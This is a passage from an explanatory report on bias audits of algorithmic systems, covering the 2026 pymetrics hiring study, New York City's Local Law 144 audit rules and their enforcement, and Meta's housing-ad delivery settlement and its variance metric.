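| Additional recommendations if the group had matched the most-selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The last three rows use the corrected count. The 25.87% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with adverse impact, and many of those applications succeeded. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives it as a share of applicants, but that share is 30.70%. The number of missing recommendations is a better measure of the harm. For Black applicants it was 11,513, or about 7% of their applications.

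The second team also tested combinations of race and sex, which the first had agreed to leave out. It found that 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. When it tested sex alone, only 17 positions had adverse impact on women and one on men.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

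### Multiple tests and missing data

The correction matters because each test can raise a false alarm. If 772 positions treated both groups identically, about 39 of them would still show a significant gap at the usual 5% level. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%. For each test, the researcher calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. The researcher then sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank $k$ for which

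$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

All results up to rank $k$ count as significant. With 772 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.00006 to qualify on its own, while the hundredth smallest only has to be below about 0.0065.

The corrected figure is the right one for describing the vendor as a whole. But the paper points out that a regulator investigating one job at one employer runs only a few tests, so the uncorrected 17.6% may be just as relevant in that case.

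Missing data on race is harder to deal with. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants about race, and 62.35% of applicants didn't report belonging to any of the four groups in the main analysis. The researchers had no names they could use to guess applicants' race, and they tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported it. That left 974 of the 1,746 positions without a result for Black applicants.

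Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they underestimated the total amount of adverse impact. They are very likely right about the number of affected positions and people. But the 10.62% could be too high or too low as an estimate for all positions, because the untested positions may differ from the tested ones, and people who report their race may differ from those who don't.

### How pooling hides a disparity

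To illustrate the problem, Stanford HAI describes a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.71, for white applicants |
| Finance job | 100 of 200 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.71, for Black applicants |
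| Both jobs pooled | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and each gap has a z of about 4.1, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. There is no gap in the pooled data, but Black applicants for finance jobs are still at a disadvantage.

In the real data, disparities seldom cancelled out so completely. Only 4 of the 877 positions tested for adverse impact on white applicants showed it. Dilution probably hid the problem more than cancellation did. Suppose a vendor serves ten jobs of equal size. Nine of its models recommend 60% of white applicants and 57% of Black applicants, while the tenth recommends 60% and 42%. The tenth job has an impact ratio of 0.70, but the pooled ratio is 0.93.

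Pooling by occupation is not much better. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, although 16.7% of the individual positions had adverse impact on them.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling results across jobs is based on a misreading of the federal guidelines, which apply to each job. They also warn that guidance for New York City's audit law appears to let vendors merge data from several employers. The best argument for pooling is that many jobs attract too few applicants from a given group to be tested separately. That is a reason to report pooled results alongside the separate ones, but pooled results can't show that each job is fair.

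### The same person rejected everywhere

The 2026 study also looked for systemic rejection, which occurs when one person is turned down for every job they apply to. Comparisons between groups can't detect this harm. Bommasani and colleagues suspected it would be more common when many employers use the same vendor, a situation they call an algorithmic monoculture.

There were good reasons to suspect this at pymetrics. It stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days, and twelve of the games were the same for every job. A bad session could therefore count against someone at several companies. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one was certain to be rejected by the other if their results hadn't changed.

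Some people will be rejected everywhere by bad luck, so the researchers needed a baseline. They calculated how often it would happen if each decision were independent of the others. If position $j$ recommends a share $s_j$ of its applicants, the chance of being rejected by all $k$ positions is

$$(1 - s_1)(1 - s_2)\cdots(1 - s_k)$$

If three jobs have recommendation rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, and the decisions are independent, an applicant's chance of being recommended for none of them is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%. The researchers calculated this chance for the jobs each person had applied to and averaged the results.

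Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, were recommended for none. If the decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, only about 0.02% of people would be rejected from all ten. The group is small, and the comparison is rough because some positions are more selective than others. The evidence is firmer for the 35,712 people who applied to four positions. About 10% of them were rejected everywhere, compared with 3% under the same rough calculation. The share of people rejected everywhere was above the researchers' own baseline for every number of applications they examined.

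The cause of the excess is less clear. The baseline treats applicants as interchangeable, but they differ. Someone poorly suited to office work might be rejected by ten employers even if none of them used pymetrics. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of systemic rejection in that experiment matched the baseline.

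That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline, Rose and Walters designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in suitability that could cause real rejections to cluster. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They showed that rejections fell on the same people more often than they would have if the decisions were independent. Reused scores and shared models must account for some of that, but nobody knows how much.

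To find out whether anyone was shut out completely, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939 of them. Even the least successful applicant received 52 recommendations. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. When the researchers simulated people applying more widely to the kinds of jobs that similar applicants had sought, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

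### Why both audits can be right

The first audit found that pymetrics's standard process produced models that met the four-fifths rule on a reference set. The second found that some models failed it on the people who applied. These findings don't contradict each other, but neither team tested why a model would pass before release and fail afterwards.

One likely reason for the failures is that the applicants differed from the reference set, which pymetrics built with equal numbers from each group and drew from people who had applied for many other jobs. It's only an inference that this difference caused the failures. Suppose a model passes 50% of white players and 45% of Black players in the reference set, a ratio of 0.90. At a particular bank, most white applicants might come from finance courses and play much like the bank's own staff, so 60% pass. If Black applicants come from a wider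 range of backgrounds and still pass at 45%, the ratio drops to 0.75 without any change to the model. Comparing each model's ratio on its reference set with its ratio among applicants would test this explanation.

The search may also have made the models look fairer than they were. pymetrics used the same reference set to guide the search and to judge the result, which favours models that happen to do well on that sample. With about 2,000 players in each racial group, the impact ratio has a margin of error of roughly 0.03 from sampling alone, so a model that scored 0.82 could easily have a true ratio just below 0.8. This too is an inference, and it could explain narrow failures but not large ones.

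Timing is another possible reason. The first audit covered only pymetrics' pre-release testing, as practised in the summer of 2020. According to the contract, pymetrics typically reviewed a live model after 12 months of use. A model with adverse impact could therefore have screened applicants for a year before anyone at pymetrics noticed. The 2026 paper doesn't report whether pymetrics caught and replaced any of the models the paper flagged.

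Pooling doesn't explain why the two audits differ, although press coverage emphasised it, because the Northeastern team tested a single model on its own. The team's report also quotes a written pymetrics procedure that called for a separate test for every combination of position and location. The data do show that pooling explains why pymetrics's 2023 study found no problem where the 2026 study found many. On their project website, Bommasani and colleagues link their criticism of pooling to the 2021 audit paper, but in their own paper they direct it at the 2023 study.

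If pymetrics followed that procedure on real applicants, it should have found many of these disparities itself. It may have missed some because the procedure excluded any group that made up less than 2% of the data for a job. Others may have come from customised models, which the first audit didn't cover. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the company's own retests.

### Whether the games measure ability to do the job

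Neither team tested whether people who do well on the games do well at work. The Northeastern auditors were computer scientists and considered that question beyond their expertise. pymetrics showed them a confidential presentation of its validation studies, and they urged the company to publish the results. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of job performance.

This gap is serious because a tool can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still be useless. A lottery would recommend every group at about the same rate in any large pool of applicants, so it would pass both audits' tests for adverse impact, but it would give the employer no information about the applicants. If the games are irrelevant to the job, applicants also have reason to complain, since they may be rejected because of how they pumped up a virtual balloon.

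The training method gives some reason for doubt, because the model learned to tell an employer's high performers from past players in general, not from people who had done the same job badly. It might therefore learn what distinguishes bankers from other people, such as habits picked up at university, rather than what distinguishes good bankers from bad ones. The one model the first audit examined in detail correctly classified 72% of the people it was tested on, but that figure measures how well it recognised the examples the employer had supplied. A model can predict its target accurately even when the target is the wrong one, as with the hospital that predicted cost when it wanted to predict illness.

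Whether the games predict job performance also affects how to judge the disparities found in 2026. An employer can defend a test with adverse impact by showing that it is job-related and necessary, but can still lose if the challenger shows that a less discriminatory alternative was available. If the games predict performance, some of the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants may have been within the law, but if they don't, the employers had no good reason to reject those applicants.

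Wilson and colleagues suggested using the performance data that pymetrics collects from employers to find out. That would help, but those data cover only people who were hired, few of whom would have had low scores. An employer could run a better test by hiring some applicants regardless of their scores and seeing whether those with high scores did the job better.

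## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

pymetrics agreed to both of its audits. New York City has made audits of some hiring software compulsory. Since July 2023, an employer there may not screen applicants with such software unless an independent auditor has compared its results by sex and race within the past year, and the employer has to publish a summary. The city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*. The law put figures online that outsiders could rarely see before. But employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them, and no result counts as a failure.

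### Which tools the law covers, and who decides

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to "automated employment decision tools". These tools use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or artificial intelligence to produce a score, classification or recommendation that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The Council left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which postponed the law twice before issuing final rules in April 2023.

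DCWP defined "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. Under the Rules of the City of New York, the law covers a tool only if the employer does at least one of these things:

- relies on the tool's output and nothing else
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgement.

Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring software, and both give its score 40% of the weight when choosing whom to interview. The first gives 30% each to a work sample and a recruiter's opinion. The law covers its use of the software because the score has more weight than any other factor. The second gives the recruiter's opinion 45% and the work sample 15%, so the law doesn't cover its use of the software.

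Only the employer knows those weights, and many employers may never have written them down. Wright and colleagues point out that the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is exempt. Groves and colleagues studied the public comments and concluded that industry lobbying helped shape the definition.

The law covers screening at any stage of hiring or promotion, not only the final choice. It doesn't cover software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite, because they haven't yet applied, according to the city's guidance, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The job generally has to be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The audit only has to compare sexes and racial or ethnic groups, so a tool that rejects older or disabled applicants can go undetected.

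### The auditor and the published summary

The employer is responsible for the audit, even if it rents the software from a vendor that understands it far better. The city has authority over employers within its borders, but many vendors are based elsewhere. A vendor may have its own product audited and share the results with customers.

The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. Auditors don't need a licence, and DCWP doesn't keep a list of approved auditors. The company being audited still hires the auditor, so in practice these are contracted audits.

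The employer has to post a summary of the audit on the employment pages of its website, or link to one there. The summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, and, for each group, the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate, and the impact ratio. It must also give the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. Alongside the summary, the employer has to state when it began using the tool.

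At least ten business days before using the tool, an employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. Applicants may ask for another selection process, but the employer needn't offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it, so most people who object to the software can be sure of avoiding it only by not applying.

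### How the auditor calculates the ratios

If a tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still publish the group's numbers and justify the omission.

A worked example in the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* shows how little one can learn from an impact ratio alone. A hypothetical tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. That satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the gap is statistically significant (z is about 2.6). The only ratio below 0.8 in the example is 0.79, for Native American women. There are only 17 of them, and selecting eight instead of seven would have raised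 their ratio to 0.90. The city requires no significance test, so a reader who looks only for ratios below 0.8 would focus on Native American women and miss the stronger evidence of a gap for Black applicants.

Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates

$$\text{scoring rate} = \frac{\text{number in the group who score above the median}}{\text{number in the group}}$$

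For tools that score candidates, the impact ratio compares scoring rates (the share of each group that scores above the median) instead of selection rates. In the city's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", the scoring rate is 75% for Hispanic men and 25% for Asian women, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that employers don't generally use the median as their cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can greatly change the result. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 16 men and 4 women, the ratio among those selected is 4/16, or 0.25. The audit would be accurate and comply with the rules, but it wouldn't measure the disparity in who was interviewed.

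### No result is a failure

The law requires no particular response to an audit, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.33 has complied. Skipping the audit breaks the law even if the tool treats every group identically. Federal, state and city bans on discrimination still apply, but a different agency, the New York City Commission on Human Rights, handles complaints under the city's ban.

The fine for a first violation is at most $500, and later violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The penalty schedule in the Rules of the City of New York sets the usual fines at $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 for each one after that. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, though they note that the law doesn't make clear whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant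 or per job posting.

An employer with a bad audit result may do better to hide it. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost much more than the city's fines. No federal agency has promised leniency to employers that disclose such a result. Employers may also prefer not to commission an audit, since they can't be made to hand over a result they don't have.

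### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a violation

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues tried to measure how many employers complied. They had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices to applicants from 13, or 3%.

Those figures are low for a city where surveys suggest that many employers use hiring software. But they don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer had to publish anything. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." They list seven possible explanations for finding nothing, which the law treats differently.

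| Why an outsider finds no audit or notice | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use an automated tool to screen people | No |
| It has decided that its tool is exempt | Depends on how much weight it gives the output |
| It uses a covered tool but hasn't heard of the law | Yes |
| It uses a covered tool while it looks for an auditor | Yes |
| It had an audit done but keeps the results private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
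| It notifies applicants by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the rules require a conspicuous place |

Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Wright and colleagues also suspect that employers' discretion skews the published results. If employers with poor ratios are more likely to decide that their tools are exempt, the published audits will make hiring software look fairer than it is. Nobody can check this without the audits that employers kept private and results for the tools they never audited.

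### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, of the American Civil Liberties Union, and colleagues did a longer search. Because DCWP keeps no central collection of audit reports, a team of six spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits if each tool and position is counted separately. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

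Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall. When the team treated the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both together as separate sets of results, 23% of the sets included a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those sets, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The others showed no clear pattern.

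The 53% may be consistent with the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of ratios were above 0.8. That study had 386 ratios from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 4% of ratios are low and they fall at random, about 70% of reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one low ratio. Many of the groups are also very small, so a single low ratio is weak evidence of bias, but it is a reason to check how many applicants it is based on.

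Some auditors also calculated the ratio differently. The city's definition divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so the ratio can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1. In those audits, the comparison group wasn't the one with the highest rate, which can make the other groups' results look better. For example, suppose a tool selects 60% of group A, 50% of group B and 42% of group C. Group C's ratio should be 42/60, or 0.70, but an auditor who divides by group B's rate gets 0.84. Most of the audits with ratios above 1 came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, which explained in its reports how its method of combining data produced those ratios.

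#### Pooled data

An employer may rely on an audit that combines data from many employers, as long as the employer contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The city sets no minimum contribution, and the employers needn't have been hiring for the same kind of job. The pymetrics data showed that pooled results can hide disparities in particular jobs.

Readers of these audits often can't tell whether pooling has occurred. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different companies, including JetBlue, Pfizer and the retailer Burlington, all for tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling is a plausible explanation, but the team couldn't confirm it. In 62% of the audits, they couldn't identify which job the employer used the tool for. An applicant reading such a report can't tell how much the results reflect the employer that posted it.

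#### Invented data

If an employer has too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data" instead. DCWP doesn't define statistical significance and sets no standards for the test data, except that the summary must explain where they came from. Of the 44 reports, 75% used records of real applicants and 16% used test data. The team couldn't identify the source for the other 9%.

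At least one auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. If a generator draws scores in the same way for every group, about half of each group will score above the median and the ratios between groups' rates will be close to 1, whatever the real tool does. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Results like these may be unrelated to how the tool treats real people.

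#### What auditors could obtain

For a study from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Groves and colleagues interviewed people who carry out these audits. Gerchick and colleagues report that the auditors often struggled to get the data they thought they needed. Some also worried that the law is so open to interpretation that a dishonest company could choose favourable data or follow the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose.

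The law doesn't entitle auditors to any particular level of access. The employer that hires the auditor usually rents the software, so it can't show the auditor the training data or the code.

Some companies nevertheless described their results in sweeping terms. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the team found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Declaring that a tool has passed is audit-washing, since the city sets no pass mark.

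### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Missing demographic data is the most widespread weakness. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The city's rules exclude them from the calculations and require only that the summary state how many there were.

An invented example shows how much the impact ratio can depend on applicants whose sex is unknown. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the published impact ratio for women is 0.90. The tool also selected 50 of another 100 applicants who didn't state their sex. The table shows three ways these applicants might have been divided between men and women.

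| The 100 unknown applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are men, half are women, and the tool selected half of each | 125 of 250 (50%) | 115 of 250 (46%) | 0.92, for women |
| The 50 it selected are men and the 50 it rejected are women | 150 of 250 (60%) | 90 of 250 (36%) | 0.60, for women |
| The 50 it selected are women and the 50 it rejected are men | 100 of 250 (40%) | 140 of 250 (56%) | 0.71, for men |

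The same published figure is therefore consistent with a small gap, a serious disadvantage for women or a serious disadvantage for men. This uncertainty depends heavily on the number of applicants whose sex is unknown. If there had been only ten, five of whom the tool selected, the worst possible ratio for women would have been 0.86.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar limits for the real audits. Suppose a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and the audit left out $x$ people of unknown sex or race. At one extreme, all of those people belong to the group and the tool rejected them. At the other, they all belong to it and the tool selected them. The group's true selection rate must therefore satisfy

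$$\frac{s}{n + x} \leq \text{selection rate} \leq \frac{s + x}{n + x}$$

The team divided both limits by the published selection rate of the most successful group. For the women in the example, the limits are 90/300 and 190/300, or 30% and 63%. Dividing these by the men's 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.60 and 1.27. For a very small group, the range covers almost every possible selection rate. If an audit has ten Native Hawaiian applicants, five of whom the tool selected, and 100 unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

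By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, and Gerchick and colleagues concede that the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead divided these people among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. They also doubt that this assumption is realistic, because people who withhold their race or sex may differ from people who report it. Both percentages show how many of the published ratios depend on people whose race or sex the auditor didn't know, not how many tools are biased.

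The city doesn't let auditors fill the gap by guessing race or sex, for instance from names. This prevents audits from reporting results based on wrong guesses, but it leaves auditors with few options. An employer that collects no demographic data may use test data, or other employers' records if it is new to the tool, so it has little reason under the law to start asking. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that auditors also publish the selection rate of people who didn't disclose their sex or race. In the example, readers would learn that the tool selected half of these people, about the same rate as for everyone else. That would be mildly reassuring but wouldn't rule out a ratio of 0.60.

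### What became public

The case for the law is that outsiders would otherwise have had almost none of these figures to criticise. Companies normally keep their selection rates by race private, and Wright and colleagues explain that even the EEOC would typically have to pursue a discrimination complaint to see them. The researchers who studied pymetrics in 2026 needed the company's agreement. Because of the New York law, anyone can go online and read the rates for tools from 22 vendors, often with the names of the employers that use them.

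The disclosure rules also helped outsiders find the bad audits. Researchers discovered the random scores because auditors have to explain where their data came from. They could also work out the effect of missing applicants because most audits included the number missing. Gerchick and colleagues have put all the results into an open dataset, which lets others compare tools and auditors. The law has also created a market for algorithm auditors, who can now test their methods on real products.

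These benefits go mainly to researchers, journalists and regulators. The law's designers also wanted to help job seekers make informed choices and to push employers towards fairer tools. Few applicants are likely to search a company's privacy policy for an audit, and employers and auditors often erased old reports by posting new ones at the same address. Wright and colleagues call the law "promising" but conclude that nobody can tell whether it has reduced discrimination. There are no comparable figures from before 2023, and the employers that publish now may not be typical.

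### How the city has enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relies mainly on complaints, and it received only two in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, to complain about hiring tools. Operators misdirected 75% of the calls, which never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for DCI,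 which conducted many of the audits with ratios above 1.

DCWP also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and it found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. DCWP had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Nobody has proved that the 17 are violations, and one company may account for several of them. But the difference is large enough to suggest that DCWP's checks were superficial.

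Both reviews of those 32 companies left out employers that ignored the law altogether, because DCWP took the companies from lists of employers with published audits. Academics and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled the lists. The Comptroller's staff did look for other leads in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, which DCWP had not done routinely.

DCWP replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and limited resources to look for them. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, since most test complaints failed to reach it. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits and more use of technical experts. But it refused to study why it gets so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without them, or to commit to fully investigating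 all the potential problems the Comptroller had found.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, without a complaint, while the Comptroller found that the law permits proactive enforcement. The law's text partly supports each view. It lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations and doesn't require a complaint first, but it doesn't expressly give DCWP the power to inspect an employer's software or records.

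By late 2026, the Comptroller's review had produced little visible change. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and the Comptroller described such action as rare. In August 2026, the city's web page on the law, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no penalties or amendments and still stated that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which lists the rules the agency plans to change by June 2027, includes horse-drawn cabs and funeral prices but not hiring tools.

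The City Council has been more active, but it has not amended the audit requirement. Its *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. *NYC Council Introduction 919*, a May 2026 bill that was still in committee in June, would create an office within DCWP to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement.

The new office might fix the misdirected calls, but applicants would still have trouble knowing when to complain, because they can't see how much weight an employer gives a score. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before they use a covered tool. Registration would make audits easier to find and harder to erase, but an employer could still avoid it by deciding that its tool is exempt. To prevent this, the city would have to make employers declare every screening tool they use and explain why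 they consider any of them exempt.

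## Meta's housing ads: a numerical limit on what the algorithm may do

A 2022 settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set numerical limits on how far the mix of people who see a housing ad may differ, by sex and by race, from the mix of people the advertiser asked for. New York City, by contrast, makes employers publish impact ratios but doesn't limit them. The settlement is an example of direct algorithm governance, which places requirements on the algorithm's own behaviour. Meta met its targets in all five of the compliance reports that the Department lists. Outside researchers confirmed that Meta's new system reduced racial skew in their test ads, but the ads also reached fewer people for the same money.

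### How neutral targeting can produce a skewed audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see an ad, such as every adult in a city. The budget seldom stretches to all of them, so Meta's software picks which ones see it. Whenever there is space for an ad on someone's screen, Meta runs an auction among the ads that target that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula by which the ads compete:

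$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the ad. Meta usually also sets the bid for each person, within the advertiser's overall budget.

Suppose an ad for a flat has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05, and Meta's model predicts that 3% of women and 2% of men will click. The ad's total value is 0.35 for a woman and 0.25 for a man. If the best competing ad has a total value of 0.30, the flat ad wins every auction for women and loses every auction for men, so no man sees it even though the advertiser asked for both sexes. Competition in real auctions varies, so the skew would be less extreme. Still, a modest difference in predicted clicks can become a much larger difference in who sees the ad, even if the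 prediction is accurate.

Outsiders can't see these predictions, so researchers use paired ads: two different ads run at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. If one reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, neither targeting nor competition from other advertisers can explain the difference, because both were the same for the two ads. Imana and colleagues report that Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and their co-workers developed this method in 2019 and found delivery skewed by both sex and race. Later studies found that job and education ads were delivered in skewed ways that may break anti-discrimination law.

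Meta tells advertisers the sex, age and media market of the people who saw an ad, but not their race, so researchers have to measure racial skew indirectly. They use North Carolina's public list of voters, which includes race. They divide the state's media markets into two sets, then upload the names of Black voters from one set and white voters from the other. If Meta reports that someone in the first set of markets saw the ad, that person must be Black. Some earlier studies repeated the test with the racial groups swapped between the two sets, in case location affected delivery.

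### The settlement

The case began in August 2018 with a complaint inside the federal housing department, which charged Meta with discrimination the following March. The Justice Department sued in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a summary of the case, describes it as the government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The government objected to three practices:

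- Meta let advertisers include or exclude people by protected characteristics.
- It offered a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, partly on the basis of those characteristics.
- Its delivery algorithms relied partly on the same characteristics to choose who saw an ad.

Meta denied wrongdoing. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it gave up the lookalike tool for housing ads and kept earlier restrictions on targeting. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to correct skewed ad delivery. The fine was $115,054, the legal maximum according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*. That sum is trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the settlement's value depended on the new system.

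The two sides still had to agree on numerical targets for how well the system must work. If they failed, the agreement would lapse and the Department would take Meta to court. They settled on targets in January 2023.

### Measuring the skew

The system compares two groups of people. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the part of that group that saw the housing ad. Each time an ad appears on someone's screen counts as one impression, and the system works with shares of impressions. For a group $g$, such as women,

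$$\text{eligible ratio}_g = \frac{\text{impressions of all ads shown to eligible users in } g}{\text{impressions of all ads shown to all eligible users}}$$

$$\text{delivery ratio}_g = \frac{\text{impressions of this ad shown to users in } g}{\text{all impressions of this ad}}$$

The variance is half the sum of the gaps between them:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_g \left| \text{eligible ratio}_g - \text{delivery ratio}_g \right|$$

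This isn't the variance of ordinary statistics. It is the share of the ad's impressions that Meta would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible ratios. Suppose men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. Then

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\left(|0.5 - 0.4| + |0.5 - 0.6|\right) = 0.1$$

Moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would make the delivery even. The formula halves the sum because each moved impression reduces both the women's surplus and the men's shortfall.

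Meta's targets use thresholds of 10% and 5%, so this ad would just meet the looser one. If an impression counted as a favourable outcome, the ad would fail the four-fifths rule, because men get 40 impressions for every 60 that women get, a ratio of 0.67. At a variance of 5%, the split would be 45 to 55 and the ratio 0.82, so the ad would pass.

The 10% threshold is even weaker for small groups. If Black users account for 10% of the eligible impressions and none of the ad's impressions, the variance is also 0.1, so an ad that no Black user saw could pass. That ad would fail under the 5% threshold, but an ad could still pass if Black users received 5% of its impressions, half their eligible share.

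The baseline also depends on how much each group uses Facebook. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women but the men see 60 ads a month and the women 40, the eligible ratio for men is 60%. This is a sensible way to predict who would see an ad if Meta ignored its content, because people who scroll more have more chances to see it. But it means the system treats delivering 60% of an ad's views to men as perfectly even. The baseline also covers only the people the advertiser targeted, so the system does nothing for those the advertiser left out.

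### Estimating race from a surname and a postcode

Users report their own sex to Meta, but Meta doesn't store their race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two clues from census data:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, postcode}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{postcode} \mid \text{race})$$

If 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white, and a certain postcode is home to 3 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents, multiplying the surname and postcode figures for each group gives a ratio of 0.3 × 3 to 0.7 × 1, or 0.9 to 0.7. A user with that surname and postcode therefore has a 56% chance of being Black.

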